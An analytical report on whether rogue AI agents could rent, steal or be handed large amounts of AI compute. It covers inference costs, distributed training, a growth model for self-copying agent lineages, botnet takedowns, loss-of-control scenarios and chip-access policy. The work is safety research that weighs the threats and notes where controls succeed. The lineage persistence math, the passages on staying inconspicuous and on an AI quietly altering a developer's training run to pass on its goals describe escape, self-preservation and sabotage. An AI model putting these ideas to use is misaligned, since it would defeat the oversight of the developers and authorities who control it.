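The table shows how many copies 10,000 H100e could run, counting a B200 or B300 as 2.5 H100e. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and its row is calculated from memory size.

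| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips per copy | H100e per copy | Copies on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 32 | 312 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 16 | 625 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 40 | 250 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 20 | 500 |

This also changes the cost of running a single copy. Renting eight H100s for $17,500 a month is enough for a smaller model, but not for K3. Four such servers cost about $70,000 a month at $3 per H100-hour, and eight B300s would cost about $44,000 at the same price per H100e. "Spot" capacity, which the provider can take back when it needs the machines, is cheaper. In November, Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight spot B300s, or about $39,000 a month.

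How much work a copy of a model does depends mostly on batching, which means processing many requests together. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight Nvidia GB300 chips. *Speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, raised this to 331. With many users at a time, vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per chip, but doesn't specify whether that includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes.

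On 4,000 of these chips (about 10,000 H100e), 500 copies of the model, each serving one user, would write about 55,000 tokens per second, or 165,000 with speculative decoding. At vLLM's highest rate, the same chips would process about 8 million tokens per second. The gain in written tokens from batching would be smaller if the model only read many of those 8 million, but it would still be very large.

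Most renters would get less than this. Lambda tested K3 on 16 B200s in two servers joined by a fast network. Handling 32 requests at a time, the model wrote 298 tokens per second in total, or about nine per request. Lambda used different chips, settings and prompts from vLLM, so the weaker links between servers explain only part of the difference. At Lambda's rate, 10,000 H100e of B200s could run 8,000 agents at once, each writing a little faster than most people read. That is more than six times the number of agents that exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident.

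Long tasks would reduce that number. Lambda's requests had about 10,000 tokens each, but an agent that has worked for hours may have to keep hundreds of thousands in memory. On Hyperstack's 32 H100s, the weights and other overheads left room for about 140,000 tokens across all requests. One agent with a long history could fill most of that space, and the copy would then lose nearly all the benefit of batching.

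Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips with fast links between them for heavy use. vLLM's *Kimi K3* also advises using several servers for production traffic. An agent with eight B300s can run K3, but it will therefore pay more per token than an AI company does, which makes it even harder for the agent to earn its rent by selling the same kind of work.

### Why training favors dense clusters

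Copies of a trained model don't have to communicate with one another, so an agent could run 300 of them in 300 places. Chips that train a model together do have to communicate, because they are all changing the same weights. In the standard method, each group of chips processes its own share of the text, then all the groups combine their results before any of them continues.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across scattered computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, combining the computers' results once would take about eight days. Training requires doing this about 235,000 times, so it would take about 5,000 years.

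Researchers have found ways to send much less data between sites. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, and the model is only slightly worse. The sites can also compress what they send. But dividing the work among more sites makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. By the same extrapolation, an agent with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 separate servers would need about four times as much, so its chips would be equivalent to about 2,500 in one place.

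Slow connections further reduce usable compute. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. When eight workers combined their results every 100 steps over 100-megabit connections, their chips were busy only 36% of the time. Doubling the connection speed raised this to 53%. Combining results every 500 steps kept the chips busy 74% of the time even on the slower connections, but the model was clearly worse at predicting text. With 16 workers sharing the original amount of work, the chips were busy only 21% of the time.

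*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by large companies, which can link their own data centers with fast private connections, from training by communities of volunteers and small firms, which have to use the public internet. The table gives recent examples of both.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s, over the internet | 7 minutes of synchronization after every 38 of training |
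| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 8 B200s per participant, over the internet | Test scores close to those of a similar-sized 2023 model |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2–5 gigabits per second | None on standard language tests |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 demonstration | 340 billion | Data centers 1,000 km apart | No meaningful loss |

Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of what strangers can train together. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, then shared updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. But LLaMA-2 was an old model, and Covenant's better training text may account for some of its success. The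 volunteers were also unreliable, and Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule when fewer took part than expected.

The companies' results are more impressive technically but less relevant to a rogue agent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a training method designed so that the failure of one site would not stop the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method needed 236 times less network capacity than the standard one. But Google, and Nvidia in the demonstration Aigazine describes, had full control of well-equipped sites, which an agent with a few servers at each of many providers would not have. Even large companies would rather keep a training run in one place, and Epoch AI expects them to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training over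 many sites (*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*).

A dense cluster has limits too, because adding chips to a training run increases how much data must move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ *FLOP*, or arithmetic operations. All the amounts of compute considered here are far below that.

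For comparison, Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, is training a 535-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way. Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run would take about three months and was going "almost boringly well". The run uses 11 Nvidia racks with 792 chips, or about 2,000 H100e, and should total 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) ("Stanford launches the Marin project, training a 535-billion-parameter model with the whole process public").

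At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100e in one cluster could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, roughly 1/200 of the 3 × 10²⁷ that Epoch AI considered enough for a frontier run at the end of 2025. A million H100e could perform nearly half of the frontier amount in the same time. If the 10,000 were scattered across small servers, the fourfold loss would leave little more effective compute than Marin has.

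An agent with 10,000 H100e would therefore have little reason to train a new model from scratch. Doing so would occupy all its chips for months and probably produce a worse model than one it could download for free. Improving an existing model is more plausible, and scattered chips are better suited to it. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems, and a smaller group of chips updates the weights based on the results. The attempts are inference, so they can run on separate servers. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to train a model with 32 billion parameters this way. Attempting the problems took about four times as much compute as updating the weights. Moonshot's gains with K3.1 Pro also came from post-training, although Moonshot presumably used far better hardware than a rogue agent would have.

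Training runs over the internet may also get much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the largest have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but at the end of 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends held, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. A rogue agent would have the same problem and could not recruit helpers as openly.

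### Starting copies faster than others remove them

A provider can end a copy that runs on its machines at any time. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent can survive this by treating every machine as disposable. The agent then continues as a *lineage*, a group of copies that start further copies, and no single shutdown ends it. The paper's condition for persistence is

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

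where λ(spawn) is the rate at which working new copies start and λ(takedown) is the rate at which providers or authorities remove them.

To see what this implies, suppose that each copy starts *s* new copies a day on average and has a probability *d* of removal each day. If both stay constant, a lineage that begins with *N₀* copies grows to

N(t) = N₀ × e^((s − d)t)

after *t* days, and doubles every ln(2)/(s − d) days. If each copy starts a new one every 10 days and lasts 20 days on average, *s* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.05. The lineage doubles about every 14 days. From a single copy of K3, it would take about 115 days to reach the 312 copies that fill 10,000 H100s.

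Money would be a much bigger obstacle than software. Hyperstack's servers downloaded the weights in about 32 minutes, and the model was answering requests 11 minutes after the program started. If the agent rents by the hour, each new copy can start paying its own rent as soon as it has work, so the copies need to earn only slightly more than they cost. Most of the AI-run businesses described above didn't earn that much. If providers want a month's rent in advance, the copies have to earn much more, because the lineage grows about 4.5-fold a month. The agent also has to find available machines, and when chips sell out, as they did in spring 2026, *s* can fall to zero while removals continue.

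Even when the condition holds, a small lineage can die out by bad luck. If removals are independent of one another, the probability that all copies eventually disappear is

(d/s)^N₀

At the rates above, a lineage that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of eventually dying out. The chance falls to 3% with five copies and 0.1% with ten. On these assumptions, the best time to stop a lineage is when it has only a few copies. Once it has dozens, removing them one at a time at the same rate would almost certainly fail.

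### Losing many copies at once

Removals are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the lineage has grown to 64 copies, which takes about 83 days from one copy at the rates above, and 48 of them run at the same provider. If that provider closes the account, the remaining 16 copies need four weeks to grow back to 64. If all 64 run there, the lineage ends that day. Its average removal rate may have been very low until then, so an agent or investigator relying on the inequality would have thought the lineage secure.

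If a shared event removes a fraction *f* of the copies every *T* days, in addition to the ordinary removals, the lineage grows only if

(1 − f) × e^((s − d)T) > 1

With the same rates and one such event every 30 days, the lineage could survive losing up to about 78% of its copies each time. An event that eliminates every copy (*f* = 1) ends the lineage however fast it was growing, so some copies must be out of reach of each event.

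Copies may share a provider, and they also run the same weights, probably use the same supporting software and may draw on the same money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three ways to divide an agent's income. In the simplest, every copy uses one wallet set up by the developer, who can stop the whole lineage from renting machines by emptying it. In another, each copy has its own wallet and sends some of its surplus to one it shares with the developer. The paper predicts that these two arrangements will appear before fully independent copies, because both pay the developer. Automatic updates, like those in Dogariu and Pouwelse's video-sharing servers, are another shared weakness.

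The two rates will also change as the lineage grows. A larger lineage is more likely to attract attention, and once an investigator has identified one copy, the next is easier to recognize. If *d* rises from 0.05 to 0.1 by the time there are 100 copies, it will equal *s*, and growth will stop at about 100 copies, or 3,200 H100s. This would meet the paper's definition of persistence, but the agent would still have far less than a "large" amount of compute.

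*Self-Sovereign Agent* answers the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents by saying that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is a reasonable reply if the question is whether any such agent could survive. But whether an AI could acquire a large amount of compute is a question about prevalence, so a control that limited every lineage to a few dozen copies would largely succeed.

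### What makes a large holding visible

Renting ten thousand H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $22 million a month, and the computing equipment alone draws about 12 megawatts. The provider's staff send bills, check payments and replace failed parts. A customer that large usually has a signed contract and a salesperson trying to sell it more. Even if the chips were divided equally among the 34 providers in EconoTimes' price survey, each would have a customer spending about $640,000 a month. Any of the staff involved might ask who the customer is, even if they aren't looking for a rogue agent.

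Small holdings are much less conspicuous. Amazon's failed coding project went unnoticed for months, and the money it wasted would have rented enough H100s to run five copies of K3 for that whole time. METR's researcher, however, expected Anthropic to find a single unauthorized copy within days or weeks. Detection probably takes longer when the activity looks like something the company has approved. A rented server might be held even longer if its bills are paid on time, since the provider has no financial reason to end the contract.

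Stolen machines are likely to be the hardest to keep, because the owner loses money while the intruder has them and will soon look for the cause. An AI backed by a company or government has much less need to hide, because its backers know about the machines and can let it keep them for years.

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI lineage from thousands of AI chips, so the closest precedents are *botnets*, groups of computers that criminals control through hidden software. The Retadup worm used its victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which security researchers call *cryptojacking*. In July 2019 French police, working with the antivirus company Avast, took over the server that sent the worm its instructions. All copies of the worm shared a design flaw that let the police use the server to remove it from more than 850,000 computers, but by then it had been spreading for years.

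A takedown doesn't always last. In January 2021 police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to distribute other malware. In April they removed Emotet from the computers it had infected. By November the botnet was back and growing, because some of its operators were still free and could infect new machines. A surviving copy of an AI agent might rebuild in the same way if it still had its weights and some money.

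Lost AI chips would probably be much harder to replace than the machines in a botnet. Retadup and Emotet ran on ordinary computers, which are plentiful, and whose owners often notice nothing and receive no bill for the lost processing power. Even hundreds of thousands of these computers, linked over home internet connections, could not run a large AI model such as K3 at a practical speed. An agent that wants to run such a model needs scarce machines with professional owners. However, an agent that can run a business or find new software vulnerabilities could respond to a takedown in ways that a fixed program can't, and the history of botnets is of little help in predicting those responses.

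### The falling share of a fixed holding

An agent that keeps all its chips but adds none will hold a shrinking share of the world's computing power as the total grows. If the world's stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, the agent's share after *t* years is its original share divided by 3^*t*. That share falls by two-thirds each year and halves about every seven and a half months.

| Holding | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
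|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 0.05% | 0.017% | 0.006% |
| 1 million H100e | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

To keep its share of a stock that triples each year, an agent with 10,000 H100e would need 30,000 after one year and 90,000 after two. If the stock only doubled each year, an agent that added no compute would still lose half its share annually.

Larger models can also reduce how many copies the same chips can run. Kimi K3's predecessor had about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, its weights would take up at least 500 GB and could fit on one server with eight H100s, so 10,000 H100s could hold up to 1,250 copies, compared with only 312 copies of K3. But the agent's chips run no slower when other people buy more, and progress can also help the agent, because it can switch to a better model of the same size whenever a developer publishes one.

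## Which loss-of-control scenarios depend on acquiring compute

Whether an AI's chips make it dangerous depends on what it would use them for. Ten thousand H100e are more than enough to run a fraud but far too few to train a frontier model. In several scenarios that worry researchers, the AI doesn't have to acquire any chips, because people have already bought the ones it would use.

### Four scenarios

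Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. Only a rogue deployment needs chips that nobody assigned to it. An AI that does damage through its ordinary work, such as by hiding flaws in the software it writes, can use the chips it already runs on.

| Scenario | Compute needed | Source | Speed | Weakest premise |
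|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents outside any company | 16–40 H100e to run one copy of a large model, about a million to rival a leading developer | Rental or break-ins | Weeks for one copy, years for a large amount | The agents can pay |
| An AI misusing its developer's cluster | One copy's worth for sabotage, most of the cluster to train a successor | The developer's chips | Hours to start, days or weeks until discovery | The AI can keep the chips |
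| An AI with growing authority from people who benefit | Whatever the company has | The company's ordinary purchases | Years | The AI keeps control if its owners change their minds |
| An AI working with a company or state | Enough to beat the partner's rivals, perhaps millions of H100e | The partner's chips | Immediate use, but control may never follow | The partner gives up control |

Rogue agents operating outside any company would need roughly $40,000 to $70,000 a month to run one copy of Kimi K3, and none of the AI-run businesses tested so far has earned that much.

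An AI running on its developer's servers doesn't have to pay for chips, find a supply of them or make do with unsuitable hardware. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how such agents might infiltrate the systems used for AI development and then scale up dangerous capabilities on those servers. Keeping control of the chips is much harder than gaining access to them, and in May 2026 METR found that only small rogue deployments were plausible.

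In the third scenario, people put the AI in charge of more and more compute because it manages the compute well and they profit from the results. The AI doesn't need to hide its use of compute or buy any itself.

A company or state might also use an AI against its rivals and supply the chips, electricity and guards. The AI would then have more compute on the first day than a rogue agent could earn in decades, but it would also be watched by a powerful organization that wants to be in control itself.

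### The debate over replication

Much of the disagreement about rogue agents concerns *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA), an agent's ability to get resources, copy itself and adjust to new obstacles without human help. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that the AI safety community was neglecting this threat. Once an agent can earn enough to pay for its own GPU, its copies can multiply. If it can also adapt to avoid removal, it may become like an endemic virus, because one surviving copy is enough to restart the spread.

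Segerie was most worried about how replicating agents would evolve. Copies that are good at avoiding shutdown and gathering resources survive longest and make the most copies, so over time the population gets better at both, even if nobody designed it to. Segerie put a 60% probability on an agent that is fully able to adapt starting a gradual, irreversible loss of control, but did not expect the earliest replicating agents to be that dangerous.

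Richard Ngo, who had earlier written about how training might reward power-seeking, replied that replicating agents of roughly human ability were not a compelling threat. He argued that they would have to operate at the fringes of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading developers with far less compute. Meanwhile, developers would be running millions of other models, some of which might be misaligned, on much more sensitive work. Ngo compared worrying about replicating agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons program during a race between the United States and China to invent something worse than nuclear weapons.

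The compute figures support Ngo's point about competition. At the efficiency of the Marin project, 10,000 H100e in a single cluster would take more than 50 years to perform the 3 × 10²⁷ operations of a frontier training run. Better training methods would shorten this, but frontier runs are also growing. Ngo added that agents using millions of dollars' worth of compute would resemble large criminal organizations, which the authorities have many ways to detect. It takes few agents to reach that scale, since fourteen copies of Kimi K3 on rented H100s already cost about $1 million a month.

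In the same discussion, Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked on METR's tests of AI agents, defended the narrower claim that rogue AIs of about human level might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Separate groups with different security arrangements would not all fail together, and hacker networks and insurgencies have often outlasted expensive campaigns against them. But he did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% or more of the world's GPUs, and he thought their position would worsen as producers took more care over who received new chips. Five percent was about a million H100e at the end of 2025, so Wijk and Ngo agree about the largest amount considered here.

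Wijk's claim is also plausible because people might not try very hard to remove an agent that pays its bills and does no visible harm. The police have more urgent cases. Removing every copy would also require dozens of countries to cooperate, which would be hard to achieve before the agents had done serious damage.

Ngo and his critics disagree mainly about what happens if developers slow down. In the discussion, critics pointed out that governments might one day want to halt AI development because the risks had become too great, and that rogue agents would ignore the halt and could use the time to catch up. Ngo answered that a world capable of stopping its largest AI companies could also stop a few rogue agents. His critics thought the agents might be harder to stop because, unlike companies, they have no employees or address.

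Catching up would take a long time in any case. Suppose OpenAI had frozen its compute at 1.7 million H100e, and an agent with 10,000 H100e quadrupled its compute every year, about as fast as OpenAI's has been growing. The agent would catch up after 3.7 years. While development continues, the agent's easiest way to improve is to download open models, which are only a few months behind the best ones. If a halt also stopped the release of new open models, the agent would have to do its own research or steal someone else's.

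Competition may keep the number of rogue agents down even if nobody hunts them. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that cheaper rivals would put a lone AI out of business, not just slow its growth. Breaking the law wouldn't save it, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run their own agents with more resources. The paper probably overstates how many agents would fail, because one lucky theft could keep a few going for years, but it argues convincingly that they wouldn't grow to 10,000 H100e.

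A small population of rogue agents could plausibly last for years, but a large one probably couldn't. How worrying this is depends on how much damage a small population could do.

### When a little compute is enough

Some kinds of harm need hardly any compute. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) tried to measure how little. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face, averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and other kinds of reasoning, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

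Puri next estimated how much compute an AI would need to generate the content for real campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images. Puri broke each campaign, such as the use of automated accounts to spread disinformation about Brexit, into posts, emails, pictures and audio clips. Puri then measured the work each item took on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, and ran simulations with varying assumptions to get a range for the whole campaign. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could handle much of each range. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars secondhand, provided more compute than even the high estimate for every campaign.

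Ten V100s have roughly the peak speed of one H100 at the precision Puri used, so a campaign that changed a referendum or stole millions of dollars might need about a ten-thousandth of the compute that counts as "large" here. It also wouldn't stand out, because Puri profiled several ordinary workloads, including protein structure prediction and transcribing customer calls, and each needed more compute than any of the campaigns.

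These figures cover only the cost of generating the material. A fraudster also needs accounts, victims who reply and a way to move the money, and Puri's simulations include none of these. The simulations also assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. The evidence on persuasion alone is better. In one experiment Puri cites, open models with as few as seven billion parameters were more persuasive on political topics than a human control group.

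People also run the kinds of campaigns Puri describes. A rogue agent could imitate them, but a criminal with the same secondhand chips could do so today, and there are many more criminals than rogue agents. The agent differs in that the police can't stop it by arresting someone, and it may want something other than money. For loss of control, fraud matters mainly as a way to pay for more compute. Disinformation can do great damage without giving the AI that spreads it control of anything.

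Attacks on well-defended computer systems need more capable models and usually more copies of them, but still not a "large" amount of compute. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident. Running them on Kimi K3 at the speed Lambda measured would have required about 1,500 H100e and cost about $540,000 for five days. Long task histories would raise that figure, and an attacker that didn't waste time trying to fool a scorer could lower it. Today's agents can earn far less than $540,000, but many criminal groups could afford it.

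An attacker can also avoid paying for compute by using smaller models. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* cites a demonstration of computer worms driven by AI agents. Such a worm can run an open model on the machines it infects, so each infected machine supplies compute for the next attack. Ordinary computers can now run only models much weaker than K3. If the tenfold yearly reduction that Puri found also applied to K3's abilities, a model with 28 billion parameters would match K3 in two years, and at four bits per parameter its weights would fit on a good home graphics card. That is a long extrapolation from benchmarks on which the best open model scored 52%. Defenders would also have better models by then, although many owners of old computers are slow to install security fixes.

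A large lead in capability could also make a small amount of compute dangerous. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. When the AI in the exercise openly went rogue, the players took a few months to shut down AI around the world. By then, a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone else, and concluded that they had lost.

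An exercise like this shows what its players believe, and they had assumed from the start that the AI was superintelligent. Their assumption about "a few computers" deserves more doubt than they seem to have given it. K3 fits on one server with eight B300s, but a more capable model may well be larger. In the same forum discussion, Wijk roughly estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would be spread over 20 servers, each with eight H100s, which would cost about $350,000 a month to rent. He thought the ordinary network connections between the servers would be borderline for running it. A superintelligence of that size would have to hide in a rented section of a data center and keep paying the rent. It would be much harder to find if it had found a way to compress itself.

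The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. If those AIs were still running, the outcome would depend more on how much compute each side had.

### When only a great deal will do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a "strategy-stealing assumption": if people have AI systems that reliably do what they want and are about as capable as the rogue ones, those systems can copy any strategy a rogue AI might use to gain power. The outcome then depends on who starts with more resources, so an agent with 0.05% of the world's compute would be unlikely to win. The assumption fails if the rogue AI is far more capable, or if some strategies work only for an AI that doesn't care whom it hurts.

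About 8,000 K3 agents could run at once on 10,000 H100e, while all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have run roughly 10 to 13 million. Rogue agents might still win a particular market by surprise, but they would need to be much closer to their rivals in number to compete across the whole economy for years.

Winning a military contest would be harder still, because data centers can't move, and a government could stop a million H100e by cutting off their electricity or destroying the buildings. An AI could hold that much hardware against a hostile state only if another state defended it.

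Training a frontier model also requires a large amount of compute, but the AI may have reasons not to do it. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the assumption in standard accounts of AI catastrophe that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. A more capable successor may have different goals from the AI that trains it and may be impossible to control, which is the same problem the AI's own developers faced. A cautious AI might therefore prefer to stay as it is.

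If Salib is right, a rogue AI would have less use for the dense clusters that training requires. It could still use scattered chips to run more copies of itself, since an exact copy begins with the same goals. But his argument depends on the AI having a choice, and an AI whose rivals improve every few months may decide to train an unreliable successor because it would otherwise be certain to lose.

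An AI inside its developer could not secretly train a frontier successor either. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100e. At Marin's efficiency, the AI would have to divert that much for about 30 years. It would have a far better chance of interfering with a training run the company already planned. By altering the data or code, it might give the next model goals closer to its own, and the company would supply all the compute. A search for diverted compute would not detect this. Altering a few files could affect how a company uses a million H100e, whereas an escaped agent would have to earn, rent and defend every chip it used. This is perhaps the best reason to take the danger inside AI companies more seriously than the danger of escaped agents.

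### Control that people hand over

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects on society. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless people change how trials work. They accuse many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's strongest critics, of assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they class AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species.

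The obstacles to buying compute fit this view well, because greater intelligence does little to shorten the wait for chips and power or to remove the need for a person to sign the lease.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, so the result describes the agents of 2026, not a permanent limit. If it holds for some time, companies will have good reason to keep people in charge of deciding what to build and why.

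But people can remove these obstacles themselves by giving an AI authority over compute they already have, so that it doesn't need to buy, steal or hide anything. An obvious task to hand over is deciding which jobs run on which chips, because the results are easy to measure. Suppose a company lets an AI assign jobs on a tenth of its cluster, finds that the chips are idle less often, and then lets it manage the rest. The AI's recommendations for new purchases also turn out well, so managers start to approve them without reading them closely. Within a few years the employees who used to do this work have left or moved to other jobs. The company still owns every chip and has the legal right to overrule the AI, but it may no longer have anyone who could run the cluster without it.

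The same thing could happen to a smaller business. A founder who owns a profitable agent has a strong incentive to rent it more servers, and then to let it rent them itself because approving each order is a nuisance. The founder passes the seller's identity checks and signs the contracts. From the outside, the result looks much like one of Segerie's replicating agents, except that it has a bank account and its owner approves of what it is doing.

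Delegation still takes time, which supports Kapoor and colleagues on speed, and none of this suggests that an AI would gain control of a million H100e in weeks. But their argument concerns society as a whole, while just five AI developers were using between 38% and 51% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a few such companies, which are unusually eager to use AI, delegated more to it, control of perhaps half the world's AI compute could change without any change in hospitals, courts or schools.

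Fear of rogue AI could speed this up. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* asks whether defeating a rogue superintelligence would require people to hand power to other AI systems, since humans may be too slow if they have to approve every action. A company under attack from AI agents that work around the clock might reasonably let its own agents move jobs, close accounts and shut down servers without asking. Together, these powers would give its agents much of the control over a data center.

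An AI working with a state would gain authority under similar pressure. A government in a military race might let its AI allocate chips because a rival had done so, and officials who objected would have to argue for moving more slowly than the enemy. But the government would also be better able than any company to monitor the AI, and rulers seldom give up power willingly. At least at first, the AI is more likely to increase the government's power over everyone else than to gain power over the government.

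Slow institutions protect against sudden transfers of control, but they can also make a transfer hard to reverse. A company that has let an AI manage its compute for five years can still cut the power, but its products might then stop working for a month while people relearned the job. If so, its managers will be tempted to put off the shutdown for as long as the AI causes only small problems.

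## Policy options for limiting compute acquisition

Most of the laws and bills that affect who can get AI chips are meant to keep them from Chinese companies, so they would slow a rogue agent only where it used the same routes. Other measures, such as better security at neoclouds or a spending cap on a company's own agents, need no new law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
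|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access | In force since November 19 | American chips in overseas data centers that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposed; passed the House in January | Remote use of chips under export control |
| Chip Security Act | Proposed; due to join the annual defense bill | Location of exported chips |
| Cloud Security Act | Proposed | Voluntary reports from cloud companies |
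| US customer-identification rule | Proposed in January 2024 | Identity of foreign cloud customers |
| EU AI Act | In force | Models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train |

### Identity checks and reports

A know-your-customer (KYC) law would make every cloud company verify its customers instead of leaving the decision to each seller. It would mostly affect small orders, because sellers already look closely at anyone who wants thousands of chips. A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks are based on an executive order from President Trump's first term, but the reporting requirement was based on an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

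An identity check costs the provider and the customer little. Its main weakness is that a real person or company can pass it and then let an AI use the machines.

Companies that sell computing power could tell the government about customers they can't assess on their own. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Reporting would be voluntary, so the companies that monitor their customers least would probably file the fewest reports.

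The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, require licenses for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations. When the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, BIS did not count cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The think tank IAPS supports closing this gap, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

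### What the November rule does

BIS has since restricted remote access without waiting for the Act, by putting conditions on the chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center that it knows will supply a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

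"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

A rogue agent would probably never trigger this rule. If it rented 10,000 H100s through a company in Ohio or France, it would exceed the threshold by a factor of 13, but the rule would not apply because the customer would not be Chinese. The rule may have helped other renters, since it was one reason Asian data centers began offering their capacity to Americans.

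The rule shows how quickly a government can act once it has the authority. BIS filed it on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Data centers that already served Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a license. A similar rule about customers nobody can identify would at least be feasible, although BIS would need a different legal justification.

### Why training thresholds miss a renter

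Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The best-known threshold is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is a reasonable way to identify the most capable new models, but these rules place duties on the company that trains a model, not on whoever rents a server to run a copy.

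An agent that downloads an open model and runs it does no training. Even if regulators counted every operation its servers performed, a single server with eight H100s would take about 220 years to reach 10²⁵ operations at the efficiency of the Marin project, compared with about two months for a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. As Puri points out, a threshold low enough to stop fraud and disinformation campaigns would also disrupt much legitimate business and research.

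### One contract or 1,250 rentals

An agent that wants 10,000 H100s for a year could try to sign one contract for all of them or rent 1,250 servers with eight chips each.

| | One contract | 1,250 separate rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $22 million | $17,500 each |
| Size compared with the November threshold | 13 times as large | 1% each |
| Power for the computing equipment | 12 megawatts at one site | About 10 kilowatts each |
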